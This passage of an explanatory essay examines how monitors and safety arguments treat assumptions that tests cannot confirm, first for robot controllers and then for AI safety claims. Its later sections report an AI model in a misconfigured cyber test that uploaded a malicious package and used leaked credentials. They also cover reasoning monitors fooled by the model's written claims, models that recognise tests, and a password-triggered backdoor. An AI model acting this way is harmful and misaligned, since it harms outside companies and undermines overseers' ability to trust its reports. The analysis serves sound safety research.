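If the true norm is at most 4, the system never makes a harmful trial, with or without the alarm. The lower alarm limit protects the system only if the true norm is above 4 and the evidence passes 2 before the harm. It can also stop the system when the true norm is between 2 and 4, even though the certification is still valid.

Certifying with the larger bound can also prevent more runs from starting. In the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, doubling the correct bound more than doubled the share of runs that never started. Doubling also may not be enough. An engineer who believed the norm was 2.5 and certified with 5 would still have used only half the true value of 10.

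### How the choice of settings affects the warning

A system that keeps repeating familiar settings will rarely refute a false bound. SafeOpt is more likely to do so because it favours uncertain settings. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) apply the method to simulated mobile networks in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, and note that the settings that could enlarge the safe set lie near its boundary. Predictions there depend heavily on the assumed smoothness, so trials there test the assumption well, but they are also the trials most likely to cause harm if it is false.

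The false assumption makes matters worse because it leads to larger steps. Castell Blasco and Bouton compared kernel length scales of 1 and 4. The longer scale assumes a smoother function, which narrows the intervals near the data, so the algorithm tends to choose settings farther away. If f is not that smooth, the algorithm may skip the intermediate settings where a warning would have appeared.

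Engineers can add trials at intermediate settings to test the bound, but these take time. In a mobile network, evaluating one setting can take up to a day. Small steps also don't guarantee a warning. Suppose the arm's margin stays at 5 up to some unknown speed and then falls by 800 per unit. The range of speeds over which the margin falls from 5 to 1, where it is still safe, is only 0.005 units wide. An engineer who raises the speed by 0.25 at a time has at most a 2% chance of testing a speed in that range before causing harm. To choose steps small enough to guarantee a warning, the engineer would have to know how steep the drop can be, which requires another Lipschitz bound.

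### Recoverable and irreversible harm

Stopping after the first refutation helps a lot if the system can recover from a harmful trial. With exact measurements, the first harmful trial at a certified setting always refutes the assumptions, so a system that stops then runs at most one such trial. Without a monitor, it might run many more.

The engineer may also be able to continue with a larger bound. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes methods with a failure budget, which allow a limited number of violations during the search. Suppose the engineer starts with B = 2.5, doubles it after every refutation, and recertifies all untried settings. If the true norm is 10, two doublings make the bound valid, so there can be at most two harmful trials. Even with a true norm of 1,000, there can be at most nine. But the engineer doesn't know the true norm,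 so can't tell beforehand whether the budget will be enough.

This also works when a failed trial returns no measurement. The review discusses experiments that an operator or an automatic safety function must cut short, from which the engineer learns only that the setting failed. If the system had certified that setting as safe, the failure alone refutes the assumptions.

Whether a crash is recoverable depends on the machine. Fiedler and colleagues note that if a crash only spoils an experiment, accepting a few crashes can allow bolder exploration and lead to a better controller. In that case, an engineer can also adjust β by trial and error until the crashes stop. SafeOpt is meant for situations where crashes are unacceptable because a single failure could destroy the robot or injure a patient.

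Engineers can sometimes make a bad setting recoverable by intervening during the trial. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to settings outside the initial safe region by learning which states a backup controller can rescue the robot from. The system may then detect a bad setting while there is still time to switch controllers. But the rescue guarantee needs its own assumptions, because the system learns from data which states are recoverable.

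If the harm is irreversible, a monitor protects the system only when the refutation comes before the harm. Neither the bound nor the readings that fit it put a lower limit on the probability that the refutation will come first. Learning that B was too low doesn't help a patient already injured by a stimulation setting, but it may protect the next patient if doctors had planned to use the same bound.

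## What does a monitor that has not fired add to a safety argument?

How much a monitor that has not fired supports a safety claim depends on how the claim uses the monitored assumption and on how likely the monitor was to catch a violation. Most monitors rarely fire, and people can easily mistake a long period without an alarm for proof that the assumption is true.

### The parts of a safety argument

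Before engineers may run a safety-critical system, they often have to present a safety argument, also known as a safety case or assurance case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the parts of such an argument. For the earlier example with five readings of 1 and a safety threshold of 0, they would be:

- **Claim:** every setting from 0 to 1 is safe.
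- **Evidence:** the five readings.
- **Argument:** the Lipschitz rule, which leads from the readings to the claim.
- **Side claim:** an assumption that the argument needs, here that f is nowhere steeper than L = 4.
- **Defeater:** a reason to doubt any of the other parts, here that f may have a narrow dip between two readings.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks engineers to search for defeaters and record them, because people tend to notice only the evidence that supports their own case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this approach, a case is incomplete until its team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Readings alone can't refute the narrow dip, so the engineer has to refute it with other knowledge or accept it as a doubt. Such doubts are easy to lose track of. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports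 that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them.

### The arithmetic of a conditional guarantee

Let A be the assumption behind a conditional guarantee. The probability of harm is at most δ if A is true, but could be as high as 1 if A is false. Together,

P(harm) ≤ δ · P(A) + P(not A).

With δ = 0.01 and a 10% chance that A is false, the limit is 0.009 + 0.1, or about 0.11, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about A.

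| δ | Chance that A is false | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.109 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.020 |

Making δ a hundred times smaller hardly changes the limit, while halving the doubt about A nearly halves the limit. δ is the probability of unlucky noise, whereas P(A) is someone's degree of belief in A. δ can still be added to the doubt about A, because the guarantee holds for every function that satisfies A and therefore for any weighted average of them.

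The total of 0.109 treats harm as certain whenever the assumption is false, which may seem too pessimistic. The full formula in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) multiplies P(not A) by the probability of harm when A is false. On the hardest function that Fiedler and colleagues tested, SafeOpt with a norm bound of 2.5 made a harmful trial in 13.4% of runs. Using that figure lowers the total to about 0.022, and the false assumption still contributes more than half of it. But 13.4% comes from one function and one wrong bound, and SafeOpt could cause harm in every run on another function.

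The effect is largest for very small risks. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall estimate should be about one in a million. The chance of a flaw may be higher than that. They cite an estimate from a statistical model that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

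A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If each has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, the chance that both do is 1%. But arguments from a Lipschitz bound and a norm bound on the same f are not independent, because a sudden drop in f makes the slope steep and the norm large, so it can violate both bounds.

### What silence is worth

Let q be the probability that the monitor would have fired by now if A were false. Suppose also that it never fires when A is true, as with exact readings. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after silence is

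P(A) / (P(A) + (1 − q) · P(not A)).

An engineer who starts with 90% confidence in A ends with 94.7% if q = 0.5, but with only 90.5% if q = 0.05. The limit on the probability of harm falls from 0.109 to 0.062 in the first case and to 0.105 in the second. Reaching 99% confidence would require a q of about 0.91.

False alarms reduce the value of silence further. If the monitor has a 5% chance of firing whether or not A is true, silence leaves the engineer's confidence in A unchanged at 90%.

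q is an average over all the ways in which A might be false, weighted by how plausible each one is. We can calculate it for the five readings if we make up the weights. Suppose A is the bound L = 4, and the only alternative is a V-shaped dip from 1 to −0.25 at a random place in the range. Since L = 4 allows a change of 1 between neighbouring readings, the monitor would fire only if one of the five readings were below 0.

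If the dip is 0.25 wide, its harmful part is 0.05 wide and has a 20% chance, q, of covering a measured setting. Five readings without an alarm then raise the engineer's confidence from 90% to 91.8%. If the dip is a tenth as wide, q is about 1.5% and confidence rises only to 90.1%. The readings are the same in both cases, so the engineer needs another source for the value of q.

More time without an alarm raises q only if the system keeps doing things that could expose a violation. Suppose 60% of the plausible violations would appear only at speeds above 12, and the robot arm never exceeds 12. Then q can't rise above 0.4, and the engineer's confidence can't rise above 93.8%, even after ten years without an alarm.

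### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around the probability we have called q. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she says that a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it if it were false. A conjecture that people keep after doing little or nothing that could have refuted it hasn't passed such a test. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) treats the requirement as a matter of degree, so that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that they come from a severe test.

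By this standard, the claim that no harmful stretch is 0.25 wide or wider has passed the most severe test possible, because any such stretch would contain a measured setting and the five readings would certainly have revealed it. The readings barely test the bound L = 4, because many functions that violate it would produce exactly the same five values.

Some narrow dips are real, so this may not be asking too much, even though a critic can always invent a dip that fits between the readings. For example, a machine may run smoothly at most speeds but shake violently in a narrow band around its resonant frequency. An engineer who knows how the machine works can say whether to expect such a band, and where.

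Mayo also distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are highly probable. An engineer may have excellent physical reasons to believe L = 4 even though the monitor has barely tested it. A safety argument is easier to judge if it presents those reasons separately from the monitor's record and specifies which violations the monitor would have caught. Readers can learn little from "no alarm in 10,000 hours" unless the argument adds that any harmful stretch wider than 0.25 would have caused an alarm, a claim that others can check.

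### What monitors are good for

The strongest reason to install a monitor is that an alarm tells people when to stop the machines. Suppose relying on a manufacturer's false bound makes one trial in a thousand harmful, and 1,000 machines each run ten trials a day. Without a monitor, the fleet runs about 3,650 harmful trials in a year. If every machine stops on the day the first harmful reading refutes the bound, the total is about ten. The monitor greatly shortens the time during which people rely on the bound, but it doesn't make the bound any more likely to be true.

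UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that operate without human supervision. It began with vehicles such as driverless cars, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes its extension to trucks. The standard requires manufacturers to define safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measured quantities with thresholds, and to attach each one to a particular claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. The standard does not let manufacturers rely on lagging indicators alone.

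Safety performance indicators (SPIs) have the same asymmetry as smoothness bounds. Ratiu and colleagues write that a violated SPI falsifies its claim, but that a claim can be false while its SPI still holds. They also list ways the scheme could fail, such as the indicators missing too many violations or the response to one coming too late to prevent a loss. As a partial remedy, they propose meta-SPIs, which monitor the indicators themselves. One meta-SPI detects accidents that were not preceded by a violation of any lower-level indicator, which would show that the early warnings don't work.

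After a violation, the manufacturer can slow the vehicles down, keep them out of certain areas or ground the fleet, and must find out which part of the safety case was wrong. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) also treats SPI violations as a sign that the argument may need an update, and says that no invalid argument should be in force once a vehicle is on the road. This aim is sensible, but SPIs cannot ensure it, because an argument can be invalid even when no SPI has been violated.

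Deciding how much credit to give for the absence of violations is harder. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a rule that raises confidence in a claim gradually while its SPI holds and lowers that confidence immediately after a violation. They test the rule on a program that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. A video frame counts as a violation if the program misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and as a success otherwise. After r successes and s violations, the belief that the SPI holds is r / (r + s + 2).

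The penalty for violations is well suited to safety, but the reward does not depend on q. The printed procedure counts a frame with no cones as a success. Starting from no evidence, 1,000 frames of empty road would produce a belief of 99.8%, although none of them could have exposed a fault in the detector. Counting only frames that contain cones would correct this. On a real road, the monitor would also need another source for the true number of cones, which the simulator supplies.

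### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Software engineers met the same difficulty decades ago, when regulators began to require extremely low failure rates. Critical equipment in airliners usually had to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program runs for t hours without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of operation without failure, or about 114,000 years, for even odds of another billion.

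Strong prior confidence would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on that confidence. In one of their examples, the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the observer must essentially have believed it before the test began.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined a popular way around this problem. Several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system takes a vote of their outputs, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the system should fail about three times in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult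 places. Butler and Finelli suppose that joint failures instead occur once in ten million hours, over 300 times as often. Even at that rate, a 100-year test would most likely include none.

Here q, the chance of seeing a joint failure in those 100 years, is only about 8%. An engineer who began with 90% confidence in independence would have 90.8% confidence after 100 years without one. Butler and Finelli conclude that, for ultra-reliable software, experiments can show such a model to be inaccurate but can never show it to be accurate.

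Littlewood and Strigini note that software is especially hard to validate because engineers cannot assume that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour. A smoothness bound supplies that assumption, so it can replace an impossible amount of testing.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their message still held, while some requirements had become stricter. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted. They also explained that engineers can support a claim only at some level of confidence, and that the achievable combinations of claim and confidence differ from system to system. They therefore rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability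 of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues likewise regard some uncertainty about safety claims as inevitable and want engineers to treat it formally.

### Reporting the range of tolerable bounds

An engineer who reports "L = 4, no alarms" leaves out two numbers that others need to judge the claim: the smallest bound that the readings do not refute and the largest bound at which the guarantee still holds. For the five readings of 1, these are 0 and 8. The engineer can then drop L = 4 and say that every setting from 0 to 1 is safe if f is nowhere steeper than 8, that the readings do not contradict this limit, and that there are specific reasons to believe it. Those reasons must come from outside the readings, but they only need to support a limit of 8, which may be much easier than defending 4.

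The two numbers also show changes that do not make a monitor fire. Suppose a sixth reading, at the setting 0.125, is 0.6. The steepest observed slope is now 3.2, so a monitor set to L = 4 does not fire, but the range has shrunk from 0–8 to 3.2–8. If the lower number ever exceeds the upper one, the engineer must withdraw the claim, even if every reading was harmless. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly criticizes run-time monitors in general for typically reporting only whether a system has violated a constraint, without a measure of confidence.

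A norm bound also has such a range, from 1.22 to about 3.07 for the five readings and the kernel exp(−|x − z|). But as Fiedler argues, practitioners can judge a slope far more easily than a norm.

A smaller claim holds for a wider range of slopes. The robot arm had a margin of 5 at speed 10 and a threshold of 1. The claim that all speeds up to 12 are safe holds for slopes up to 2. A claim that covers only speeds up to 11 holds for slopes up to 4, and one that covers only speeds up to 10.5 holds for slopes up to 8.

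The 2-kilowatt heater from earlier shows how to argue that a system is safe between readings. Suppose its water must not exceed 90 degrees, and a thermometer checked every 30 seconds always shows 60. The water is safe between readings if it never warms faster than 1 degree per second. The readings cannot confirm this limit, but the heater's power supports it, because 2 kilowatts can warm a full kilogram of water by only 0.48 degrees per second. Unless someone has fitted a stronger heater or the thermometer is faulty, the argument fails only if the tank holds less than about 0.48 kilograms of water. A level gauge can detect this and cut the power. If the gauge works and has not fired, that is strong evidence that the tank holds enough water, because a low level would almost certainly have triggered it.

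## What follows for AI safety claims that rest on assumptions?

Many AI safety claims resemble SafeOpt's guarantee, although such claims seldom mention a Lipschitz bound or a norm. A test or proof supports the claim only if some assumption also holds in cases nobody has examined. Some of these assumptions are much easier to confirm than others.

### Robustness scores

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size can fool the network, but a failed attack doesn't show that no such change exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates the distance within which no change can fool the network.

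The score applies the Lipschitz rule with a threshold of zero. For a photograph of a cat, let the margin be the network's output for "cat" minus its output for "dog". If the margin is 3 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, no alteration smaller than 1.5 can turn the cat into a dog. The hard part is finding the steepest slope near the photograph, which CLEVER estimates as follows:

1. Pick 1,024 random inputs within a set distance of the photograph, compute the slope of the margin at each, and keep the largest.
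2. Repeat this until there are 500 such maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maxima of bounded quantities, to the 500 values.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant and divide the margin by it.

This assumes that the slopes at unsampled inputs continue the pattern of the sampled ones. Weng and colleagues tested how well the distribution fitted the maxima. For nearly every image the test did not reject the fit, which they took as validation. But a good fit to the sampled slopes can't show whether there is a steep stretch that no sample hit.

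An attack refutes a CLEVER score if it fools the network with a change smaller than the score. Weng and colleagues checked this on three large image classifiers. The stronger of two attacks refuted the score for at most 4% of images on two of the networks, but for 15% to 25% on the third, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for. They point out that in these cases the change was usually only slightly smaller than the score. CLEVER therefore did fairly well as an estimate, but Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

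Goodfellow's counterexample is an easily fooled network that first rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. The output doesn't change between levels, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, even though an attacker can still fool it by moving pixels to other levels. Rounding creates jumps, and CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. If the ramps take up a trillionth of the range and the image has 784 pixels, the chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples has a pixel on a ramp is about 0.04%. Goodfellow adds that a computer's ordinary rounding errors can flatten slopes in the same way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when they do.

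*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) adapted the CLEVER score to networks that apply a non-differentiable transformation, such as rounding, to their inputs. This helps when the tester knows about the transformation, and Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who finds and removes the cause of an inflated score may get a reasonable estimate. But a flat region that nobody has noticed can still inflate the score, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concludes from Goodfellow's argument that CLEVER has a "soundness problem".

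Later work on certified robustness moved to methods that produce real bounds. For small networks, a program can compute a Lipschitz bound from the weights. For larger ones, researchers developed randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. Averaging over noise smooths any function, so the probability of each answer can't change sharply with the image, whatever network is used. The tester then only has to estimate one probability at one image, by sampling. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies are all classified as "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.3% of all such copies would be. If so, no alteration smaller than about 1.23 changes the smoothed answer.

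The tester can confirm this claim because the smoothness comes from noise the tester added. The remaining assumption is that attackers will make only small alterations, which may be false.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or the probability of a violation is below some limit.

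Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a tank. The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar, and the world model includes the pump, the valve and the tank. A proof that the system meets the specification covers the real tank only if the world model allows for everything the real tank can do. An observation that the model rules out would refute this assumption but, as with a smoothness bound, no finite record of the tank's behaviour can confirm it.

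Dalrymple and colleagues address model validity in several ways. They require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. If engineers expect the pump to raise the pressure by 1 to 2 bar a minute, the model might allow anything up to 5. This works like choosing a larger L, and it also means the system is allowed to do less. The definition also allows for a set of world models or a probability distribution over them. The model need not be complete, so a model of the tank can leave out whatever cannot affect the pressure.

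Critics can reply that deciding what to leave out is an assumption about the world. Engineers can defend that decision for a tank with well-tested physics, but nobody can list the ways in which an AI system's advice to millions of people might cause harm, let alone put limits on them.

This disagreement has become more important in 2026 because proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new AI model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a version that a computer can check. A proof of that kind needs no world model, because mathematicians can choose their axioms. A proof about a tank depends on how the tank behaves, and a faster prover doesn't help engineers find that out.

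### Bounds on harm from a list of theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, starts from a list of theories about the world instead of a single model. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates after every observation. Before each action, the system uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible.

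The proof uses Ville's inequality, as the betting monitors do. If the true theory is on the list with prior probability p, the probability that its posterior probability ever falls below δ · p is at most δ. So if the system keeps every theory whose posterior probability is at least α, and α is less than δ · p, it keeps the true theory forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is kept, the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory is at least the true probability of harm.

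An engineer who sets δ = 0.01 and α = 0.0001 therefore assumes that the true theory had a prior probability above 1%. This 1% threshold has the same role as the norm bound B. If the true theory is missing from the list, its prior probability p is zero and no choice of α works.

Suppose the list for the tank's relief valve contains only two theories, each with a prior probability of 50%. Under one the valve always opens, and under the other it fails half the time. After 20 successful openings at low pressure, the second theory's probability is about one in a million, so the system discards it and calculates that the valve can't fail. But the valve jams at high pressure, a possibility neither theory includes.

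The first jam contradicts the theory that the valve always opens. Bayes' rule then gives the other theory, that the valve fails half the time, a probability of 100%. But a valve that fails half the time would produce at most one failure in 21 openings only about once in 100,000 series. Bayes' rule compares the theories only with each other, so it can't show that both are wrong. A separate test, such as a betting monitor, could refute both on that evidence, but only after the valve had jammed.

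Engineers could make the list so long that it almost certainly includes the true theory, but the prior probabilities must add up to 1, so a long list leaves little for each theory. If a million theories have equal priors and δ is 0.01, α must be below one in 100 million. The system must then see at least 4,600 successes in a row before it can stop planning for a valve that fails once in 1,000 openings.

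### Showing that a dangerous ability is absent

Developers also test whether an AI model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time.

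Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns novel weapons. The evidence is in the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on demanding scientific tasks in two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

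Some results support Anthropic's judgement. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and treating small variations on existing work as new.

Other results suggest the model is getting closer to the threshold. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.

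All these figures describe what particular people achieved with the model in a limited time. The 3 out of 10 is only the best result so far, just as the steepest slope between readings is only the steepest measured so far. The teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, which were not necessarily due to the model's abilities, so better software alone might raise the scores.

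Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold, but asks what result would have counted as crossing it. Unless Anthropic sets a number in advance, nobody can say which result would refute its claim. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a step change beforehand. The scores have risen gradually from model to model, but at some point someone may find a way around the weaknesses that have kept them low. That could happen between two rounds of testing, without a new model.

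Tests can confirm a narrower claim. If 16 independent attempts at a task all fail, we can be 95% confident that attempts of the same kind succeed less than about 17% of the time. But this covers only people like the testers, with the same time and tools. A group that wanted to build a weapon might spend months on it and would need only one success.

### When a sealed test is not sealed

Before releasing a model, Anthropic also has it try to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic turns off the safeguards against hacking for these tests, so the tests are safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases in which this assumption was false. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity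 incidents*. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

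A single connection to an outside computer refutes the assumption of isolation, and here such connections came well before the worst harm. Mythos 5 had tried to use credentials for payment services, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and registered an account with a disposable email address before it published the package. A monitor that ended the session at the first outside connection would have stopped it in time.

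But a refutation protects people only if someone notices it. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If those four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would give 95% confidence that the search detects more than 47% of them. They probably weren't, because known incidents tend to be the easiest to find.

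Isolation is easier to confirm than a norm bound because engineers build the test environment themselves. They can unplug the network cable, or list every permitted connection and block the rest. Their confidence comes from knowing how networks work, much as the limit on the water heater comes from physics. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

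But isolation doesn't make the model itself safer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

The incidents also undermined the assumption that a model's written reasoning reveals why it acted. The models often wrote that the real targets they attacked were part of the simulation, and in July Anthropic thought this belief explained the attacks. Anthropic then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

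A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning has the same weakness. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that read the reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they relied on the model's statements that nothing was real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a test that does. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show how often they would act harmfully on the real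 internet.

### How a 2026 risk report states its assumptions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its main argument about misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, consists of eight numbered claims. A later part lists the argument's limitations, known as defeaters in safety cases. The table matches three of the claims with limitations that would undermine them.

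| Claim | Limitation |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Their covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes |
| Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
| Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects |

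Capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow, which limits all three claims. This concern is close to Mowshowitz's worry about a step change. It is also a doubt about smoothness, because evidence from earlier models supports a claim about the next one only if a somewhat larger model behaves somewhat similarly.

The report gives four arguments for its claim about pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and a direct assessment of them. These arguments are not fully independent, because if models recognise tests and behave better in them, both the experience with earlier models and the direct assessment become much weaker evidence.

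An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models. Some monitors review activity afterwards, others block actions, and Anthropic evaluates how well the automated reviews work. Monitoring can expose harmful behaviour that the safety argument treated as unlikely. It is less suited to testing the claim about covert capabilities, because monitors can't detect an ability that a model never uses.

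In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, explaining that the cybersecurity incidents had made it more uncertain. A safety argument should respond to contrary evidence in this way, but the revision came too late for the companies whose systems the models entered.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a stricter rule. Regulators would require developers to identify and justify every assumption behind a safety case that relies on tests, and development would stop if they could not. Listing limitations, as Anthropic does, meets only part of this requirement. It is harder to decide what counts as adequate justification when tests can't confirm the assumption. Demanding proof would stop all development, but almost any developer could meet a standard that required only that there be no warning signs.

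### Where the comparison with norm bounds breaks down

The proof that data cannot confirm a norm bound assumes that people can learn about f only by measuring it. Developers can also inspect an AI model's weights and internal activity, so in principle they could confirm claims that testing cannot. They can already confirm Lipschitz bounds this way for small networks. For the largest models, inspection still gives much weaker evidence. When Anthropic analysed the internal activity of Mythos 5, the results only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state.

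Some safety claims are statistical and don't have to hold for every input. Suppose a developer claims that a model gives a harmful answer to fewer than one in 1,000 user requests. If 2,995 requests drawn at random from last month's traffic produce no harmful answer, the developer can be 95% confident that the claim was true for that month. But the result doesn't apply to next month if users start asking for different things, and it doesn't show that the model is safe against an attacker who searches for the one request in a million that gets a harmful answer.

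A norm bound also has an exact meaning, whereas the claim that "the model lacks the ability to help build a novel weapon" has no agreed mathematical form. The claim's meaning depends on who uses the model, for how long, with which tools, and whether they may retrain it. Experts must also decide what counts as success. Until these details are settled, people can disagree about whether a test result refutes the claim, and no one can prove whether tests could ever confirm it.

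The unseen dip still has a counterpart here. A developer could train a model to refuse every dangerous request unless it contains a secret password of 20 random characters. Testers who didn't know the password would almost certainly never find it, and their results would look the same as for a model without the hidden behaviour. Testing every possible request would reveal the behaviour in principle, since the number of requests is finite, but there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible requests of 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, which is far too many to test.

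Testing an AI model is harder than measuring f in one respect. The robot arm has the same safety margin at speed 12 whether or not anyone measures it, but a model that can detect tests may behave well in every test and differently in real use. Even a large random sample of test scenarios then gives no statistical guarantee about real use, because the model can detect the difference.
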